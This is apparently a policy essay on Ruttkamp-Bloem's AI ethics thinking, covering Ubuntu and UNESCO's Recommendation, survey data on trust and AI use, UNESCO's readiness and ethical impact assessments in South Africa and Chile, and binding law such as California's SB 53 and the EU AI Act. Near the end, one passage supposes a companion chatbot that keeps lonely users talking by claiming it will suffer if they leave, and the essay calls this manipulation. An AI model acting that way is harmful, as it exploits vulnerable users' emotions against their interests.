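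A comparison of the texts supports her on one important line. In the draft, harm to anyone harms the whole. The adopted version is weaker. It states only that the greater whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive", which is compatible with a whole that does quite well while some of its parts suffer. A company that underpays its data labellers could endorse the adopted sentence much more comfortably than the draft.

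The other changes are harder to regret. The words "harmony" and "consensus" were removed, and protection for "freedom and autonomous decision-making" was added. Governments can invoke harmony to silence people, and Chinese internet users used to joke that the censors had "harmonised" their posts. The bond of solidarity, which was not in the May draft, remained after the negotiations. None of the three versions of the value mentions Ubuntu.

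The example also complicates Ruttkamp-Bloem's argument. Yilma counts six Africans among the 24 experts, and Ruttkamp-Bloem herself chaired the group, but the African participants still didn't get the wording they wanted. Participation and familiar terms are therefore separate benefits. Nobody has shown, either, that African ministries or developers would have followed the original wording more faithfully.

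### How much Ubuntu can contribute

Ruttkamp-Bloem warns against speaking of Africa as homogeneous and acknowledges that Western philosophers such as Charles Taylor and Michael Sandel also criticise individualism. Even so, her argument relies heavily on a contrast between an individualist West and a communal Africa.

Yilma doubts that Ubuntu is clear enough to guide a developer or widespread enough to represent the continent. Attempts to list its contents produce words like "solidarity" and "consensus", which are not distinctively African. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's account of African ethics leaves out the Arab north. Even in South Africa, Ubuntu appeared in the interim constitution of 1993 but not in the final one. Yilma also examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, and found ideas resembling Ubuntu only in Benin's, which doesn't use the word.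 The African Union's 2024 strategy mentions Ubuntu, but only among the values that future guidelines should "respect".

The objection that Ubuntu is too vague would also rule out fairness. The COMPAS dispute showed that fairness is vague, but it became usable because lawyers and statisticians spent decades arguing over what it requires. South African judges have begun similar work on Ubuntu. In *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers* (2004), the Constitutional Court drew on Ubuntu when it refused to let a city evict a group of squatters. Ubuntu can therefore inform a particular decision, although AI developers have no comparable body of rulings to consult.

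The national strategies are also hard to interpret. Yilma notes that digital ministries led much of the drafting, and that Mauritius used Western policies as its benchmark. Officials may have copied the OECD because they regard it as the serious source, as Ruttkamp-Bloem's account of epistemic injustice would predict. Or they may have considered Ubuntu and found no use for it, and five strategies are too few to show which explanation is right.

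Yilma's point about geography is a stronger objection. Ruttkamp-Bloem ends by suggesting that Ubuntu could unify a global account of AI ethics. But by her own standard, people should recognise the terms of the rules they live under, and an Egyptian official may find Ubuntu no more familiar than the vocabulary of the OECD, whose AI principles Egypt has formally endorsed. Her premises fit better with principles chosen more locally. For example, the members of Masakhane, a grassroots organisation that builds language technology for African languages, chose their own principles, which include Ubuntu and the demand that Africans decide which data represent their communities.

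### Culture within the limits of international law

Ruttkamp-Bloem proposes that culture should "perhaps be the global calculus" for AI ethics. She means that communities would interpret shared values in their own terms, within the limits of international law. The word "calculus" is misleading because it implies that culture settles ethical questions, when international law overrules culture wherever the two conflict.

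Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to predict a patient's risk of an inherited disease. In one town the staff might invite the family to hear the result, and in another they might speak to the patient alone. Human rights law can accommodate both customs as long as the patient is free to object. If she objects, her right to privacy prevails, whatever her relatives think. Culture therefore has a useful but fairly modest role, which is to shape the default within limits set by law.

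The limit matters because members of a culture disagree about what it requires. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) describes a feminist critique by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who argue that patriarchal interpretations of Ubuntu may reproduce marginalisation. A woman marginalised in this way needs a law that she can invoke against the people who claim to speak for her community. Ruttkamp-Bloem calls for a protocol for cultural engagement in AI ethics, which would have to settle who speaks for a community. Consultation alone won't settle this. Van Norren warns that it does not automatically reach African philosophers or sages, because so many Africans have had a Westernised education.

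International law is also less foreign to Africa than the contrast with the West implies. Almost every African state has ratified the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which sets out duties to family and society alongside individual rights, a combination Gyekye would have largely accepted.

### Does adoption require trust?

Ruttkamp-Bloem also makes an economic argument for taking culture seriously. She holds that trust in AI, its full adoption and the realisation of its benefits are each necessary and sufficient for the others. If so, a government that wants the economic gains must first earn its people's trust.

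As a claim about ordinary use, this is false. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% in two years, while the share of employees using it at work rose from 54% to 67%. In every Asia-Pacific market that Ipsos (2026) surveyed, most people did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, including 79% in China. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

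Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, so differences in trust account for a little under a quarter of the variation in use. The correlation doesn't show which comes first, since people may come to trust a tool because they have found it useful.

Ruttkamp-Bloem could reply that she wrote about full adoption. Someone who lets a chatbot draft letters but refuses to show it their medical records has adopted AI only in part. Nicole Gillespie makes a similar but more cautious point in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, where she calls trust central to "sustained" adoption. Her claim may be true, but testing it would take years of data. If full adoption means using AI and being willing to rely on it, however, then it requires trust by definition, and Ruttkamp-Bloem's claim predicts nothing. Trust is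 also not enough for adoption, since a person without electricity can trust AI completely and still have no way to use it.

The African figures are harder to reconcile with Ruttkamp-Bloem's view that epistemic injustice is among the things that make trust hard to establish in Africa. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of respondents in Nigeria, 71% in Egypt and 62% in South Africa were willing to trust AI, compared with between 25% and 28% in Finland and Japan, which are among the rich countries that have dominated the debate. The survey was online, so it excluded people without internet access, but other surveys are consistent with its findings. allAfrica (2026) published findings from ten African and South Asian countries in which young adults were generally more optimistic about AI than their Western peers. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026)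 reports high levels of worry in Western countries.

High trust weakens the economic argument for ethics, because a government can apparently get people to use a system widely without earning their trust. But it strengthens the argument from harm, since people who trust a bad system will give it more of their data and check its answers less. Ruttkamp-Bloem makes a stronger case when she tells the Rathenau Instituut that companies have to earn trust in every context and keep earning it. The Tanzanian app would have failed to meet that standard no matter how many people had downloaded it.

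## From principles to instruments: UNESCO's assessments and the law

The UNESCO Recommendation is a good test of Ruttkamp-Bloem's complaint about ineffective guidelines, because its lead drafter knew about the problem and had a chance to address it. The main remedy was to supplement values and principles with a long list of things governments should do.

### From a value to a policy

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy action. The values are motivating ideals, such as respect for human dignity. The principles spell out the values more concretely, and the policy actions are supposed to put both into practice.

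When a bank or a ministry makes a decision with the help of AI, the value at stake is respect for dignity and human rights. Under the principle of transparency, people should know that AI informed the decision. If the decision affects their rights, they should be able to get the reasons and put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct it. Under the policy area on governance, states should set clear transparency requirements and ensure that someone investigates and redresses harm. The Dutch bank would have fallen short of the transparency principle, because the customer with the frozen account reached an employee who found the explanation plausible but couldn't change anything.

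Some provisions are close to Ruttkamp-Bloem's concerns. Under these provisions, states should make it easier for people from poorer countries to travel to international meetings on AI. Companies from countries with ethical standards should apply those standards to AI systems they export or use abroad, which would rule out much ethics dumping. Nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

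Nearly all of this is worded as what "should" happen, and the text that member states adopted recommends that they apply it "on a voluntary basis". UNESCO's constitution does oblige them to submit a recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. But a government can meet both obligations by submitting the text, taking no further action and truthfully reporting this.

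Ruttkamp-Bloem led the drafting, as Gabriela Ramos, who ran UNESCO's work on AI ethics, recalled in the Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025), but others also shaped what followed. Member states negotiated the experts' text and shifted its emphasis in places. The experts' draft (UNESCO, 2020) said that addressing ethical risks "should not hamper innovation". In UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), this became "innovation and development". The UNESCO secretariat later designed the two main instruments, with guidance from another group of more than 20 experts.

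Ruttkamp-Bloem's thinking is easiest to recognise in the Recommendation's description of ethics as a "dynamic basis" for evaluating AI, which resembles the dynamic system she proposed in 2020. She has also defended the instruments, and in her 2023 slides she put readiness and policy actions under the heading "Actionability", so she evidently regards them as part of the answer to her complaint.

### The readiness assessment

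The readiness assessment is a long questionnaire about a country. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) divides it into five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. Some answers are numbers, such as the share of people with electricity or the distance to the nearest data centre. Others describe institutions. If a country has a national AI strategy, for example, the assessors record whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan and a body in charge.

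UNESCO begins an assessment by securing political support and setting up a national team of officials, academics, and people from civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation conducts the assessment with the team's support. After a launch event with training, the team gathers the data, may meet halfway through to deal with gaps, and presents a draft report at a final workshop. UNESCO then publishes the country report, with a roadmap of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen, but does not rank countries. A government can ask to repeat the assessment later.

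The methodology captures part of what Ruttkamp-Bloem calls AI ethics capital, since it covers AI talent, research on ethical AI and public sector capacity. It is much weaker on habits. A country could have a strategy, a budget and a dedicated body while its developers carried on as before. The methodology includes a question about efficacy, but assessors only have to find out whether anybody has assessed the strategy, not assess it themselves.

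Relying on outside organisations also has a drawback. The Global Center on AI Governance led the assessment across nine countries in 2024 and presumably learned a great deal from it, but a ministry that receives a finished report doesn't acquire the same skill. The national teams and the training are meant to prevent this, and how well they succeed probably depends on how much of the work the officials do.

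### The ethical impact assessment

The second instrument, UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), covers a single AI system. It is mainly for officials who buy AI for governments, although companies can use it too. Officials should start the assessment before the purchase, while they can still decide not to use AI at all. They return to it when choosing a supplier and writing the contract, and at regular intervals once the system is in use.

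The assessment has two parts. In the first, the project team describes the system and its purpose, and considers whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve that purpose. The team should not proceed with a system for social scoring or mass surveillance. It also records who is responsible for what, how it will involve the people affected, and whether users can opt out of the system's output, challenge it or reverse it. In the second part, the team checks whether there are adequate safeguards for each of UNESCO's principles, and lists the good and bad effects the system might have under each one in its particular setting.

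Buyers often can't answer these questions, because they didn't build the system and may not own the data. UNESCO suggests sending the relevant parts to the companies bidding for the contract and using their answers to help choose between them. This gives bidders a reason to take the questions seriously, but also a reason to oversell their products, and an official who can't judge the answers will favor the best-written ones.

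The link to procurement is still the most promising feature of the scheme. The questionnaire is voluntary, but a ministry can turn an answer into a binding contract term, for instance that the supplier must test error rates in every district before launch, and withhold payment if the supplier fails to do so. Lerato, the developer in the credit-scoring example, had nobody outside the company who could insist on a delay. A public lender buying her model could have insisted on one.

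UNESCO's guidance has a weakness that bears on her case. UNESCO advises that the detail of the answers and the extent of any mitigation should be proportionate to the project's scale, expected impacts and "urgency". Some allowance for emergencies is reasonable, but a manager who wants to release a model quickly can call it urgent, and UNESCO leaves most such judgements to the buyers. It encourages governments to publish completed assessments, which would at least let outsiders see what a team had skipped.

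### South Africa and Chile

South Africa ought to be a favourable case. It is Ruttkamp-Bloem's country, and Ramos, then campaigning to become UNESCO's director-general, wrote in June 2025 that it had been among the first to implement the Recommendation.

According to South Africa's readiness assessment, only 15% of the population had basic skills in information and communication technology, against a global average of about 44% (UNESCO, 2025). For advanced skills, the figures were 5% and about 7.5%. UNESCO advises countries with such gaps to invest in AI talent and expand education and retraining. South Africa is further behind on basic skills, at about a third of the global average, than on advanced ones, at two-thirds, so ordinary computer lessons may matter more than another centre of excellence. An earlier South African policy framework, as summarised by the OECD, includes public awareness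 campaigns, but also dedicated AI research centres, supercomputers and incentives for start-ups.

South Africa has not since adopted a national AI policy. The government published a draft for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, later explained the collapse by saying *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, which Whitehead (2026) used as a headline. In August, McLeod (2026) noted in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report* that the World Bank's list of economies with a national AI strategy did not include South Africa.

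The public will not see a new draft until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026). President Cyril Ramaphosa has promised a national action plan within 90 days, Whitehead reported in *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days* (2026), published on 24 November. If Ramaphosa meets that deadline, the plan will be ready around late February 2027, before the public can read the policy it would presumably implement.

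The readiness assessment didn't cause this failure, and a longer questionnaire probably wouldn't have prevented it. South Africa doesn't lack assessments either. BMZ Digital.Global's *South Africa's readiness for AI integration* describes a separate one backed by Germany's development ministry. The department lacked the habit of checking a document before publishing it. This partly supports Ruttkamp-Bloem's emphasis on character, although a rule requiring a second official to check every reference might have worked just as well. *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa's AI policy* (Malisa-van der Walt, 2026) argues that the next draft will have to win back the public's trust.

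Chile's experience is more encouraging. Chile was the first country to complete the assessment and publish the report, and a consultancy did the work in under a year, according to indicelatam.cl. The assessors found that ministries struggled to coordinate on data quality and data sharing, and that Chile had no policy on AI and the environment. UNESCO presented the report as a source of recommendations for updating the national AI policy. In May 2024 the government issued an updated policy and sent an AI bill to Congress.

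UNESCO hopes for this sequence, in which findings lead to recommendations and then to policy. But Chile had already adopted a national AI policy in 2021, and the assessors knew that an update was on the agenda, so the government might well have revised the policy without them. The assessment more plausibly affected the revision's content than whether it happened, and even a good policy affects what developers do only indirectly.

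### Completed reports and changed conduct

By UNESCO's latest count, from November 2025, more than 70 countries are carrying out the readiness assessment, up from about 50 around the time of Chile's report. These countries have not necessarily finished the assessment or acted on the results. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) reports that the assessors consulted more than 600 people for India's report, which was launched at the country's AI summit in 2026. CIPIT's *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes Namibia's report as laying the foundation for a future strategy.

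Consultations and foundations are worth having. They are also what a country would produce if nothing else were going to change.

The ethical impact assessment could supply better evidence, because it concerns particular systems. UNESCO is working with 18 countries to pilot both instruments. Each country could report how many systems its officials assessed, how many they changed as a result and how many they decided not to buy. These figures could mislead, because governments that volunteer for a pilot probably already care more about ethics than others do. Comparing a ministry's purchases before and after it adopted the assessment would partly address this. Someone would also have to check whether the changed systems treated people any better.

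Alongside the two assessments, the Recommendation already lists a third method that UNESCO can develop, for evaluating how effective AI ethics policies are before and after governments introduce them. UNESCO has made the two assessments the "core pillars" of its programme, but the third method matters most for the complaint that Ruttkamp-Bloem raised in 2020.

A recent case from Belgium shows that that complaint persists. The Flemish government already had principles for its own use of AI, including that it should be democratic, trustworthy and human-centred. A Flemish research centre then worked with UNESCO's AI ethics team and the government's AI experts, through conversations with experts and three workshops, to develop a shared vision of how to govern that use. In October 2026 they published six points in Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* ("Give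 your AI principles a backbone"). The backbone consists of guidelines, procedures, clear responsibilities, awareness and monitoring.

This advice is sensible and close to what Ruttkamp-Bloem was asking for six years earlier. But the project's main result so far is a vision. It contains the right questions, such as which rules staff must follow and what happens when they don't, and the administration still has to turn them into binding procedures.

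A critic could fairly object that if organisations ignored dozens of voluntary guidelines, they can also ignore a voluntary Recommendation and its two voluntary questionnaires. In a flyer about the Recommendation, UNESCO justifies the two tools by saying that it is impossible to regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation. That is true, but it only supports using assessments in addition to law. It doesn't show that they achieve anything where there is no law.

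UNESCO's better answer, in the Recommendation itself, is that non-binding instruments can become binding. The Recommendation calls for governments to adopt a regulatory framework for ethical impact assessments, particularly for public authorities, and such a framework could make the assessments mandatory. In her foreword to the readiness methodology, Ramos wrote that the Recommendation rests on the belief that self-regulation is insufficient. So the objection does not apply to what UNESCO intends, but it still applies to any country that has not made the instruments binding, which for now includes South Africa.

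### Ethics as a warning, law as protection

Ruttkamp-Bloem told TUM IEAI that AI ethics is soft law, that in some cases it can't do for governance what human rights law can, and that international law is the "bottom line". She calls ethics "the first kind of flag" for human rights problems.

A companion chatbot might keep lonely people talking by telling them how much it will suffer if they leave. This may not break any law in a given country. Someone has to notice it, explain that it is manipulation and not just good marketing, and show that the users can't easily protect themselves. Legislators then have a reason to act and some idea of what to prohibit.

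This is an attractive division of labour, and it partly answers the suspicion that companies promote ethics to avoid regulation. If ethics identifies where people need legal protection, more ethics should lead to more law. But this division works only if the people who raise concerns can make someone respond. Ruttkamp-Bloem holds that people have ethical entitlements, which place positive duties on governments and all other AI actors to ensure that AI doesn't threaten anyone's chance of a life of wellbeing. In her slides she calls civil society the most powerful weapon against harmful systems. Campaigners can turn a warning into a political demand, though mostly in countries where they are free to campaign.

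She also told TUM IEAI that international regulation will be some people's only protection. But human rights treaties bind states, and generally reach a private company only through national law. She presumably means people whose governments haven't passed or enforced such laws. If a foreign company's system harms them, the treaties may be of little use without a court or regulator that will hear their case.

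Her talk *What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?* addresses the same relationship. In the abstract, she says she will suggest how AI ethics can help uphold human rights law, and how to separate AI ethics from discussions of AI safety while keeping the two connected. One could draw that line by defining safety as preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, while ethics also covers whether anyone should build the system and who bears its burdens. The Dutch bank's monitoring software could have been safe in this sense and still have wronged the customer. The Recommendation does not separate the two, because it includes "safety and security" among its ten ethical principles.

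Ruttkamp-Bloem's keynote in Wageningen on 5 November 2026 was titled "AI Ethics as Design for Resistance". The title alone does not show what she argued there.

Binding law in 2026 also has gaps. California's SB 53 has been in force since January. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Developers still write their own frameworks, much as companies wrote their own guidelines, but they can now be penalised for breaking them. The law does not protect the customers of an ordinary lender.

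The EU's AI Act goes further, because it treats credit scoring as high-risk and requires lenders to assess how such systems affect fundamental rights. But legislators have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July 2026. Until December 2027, European lenders can use UNESCO's questionnaire to examine their models for such effects, but they don't have to.
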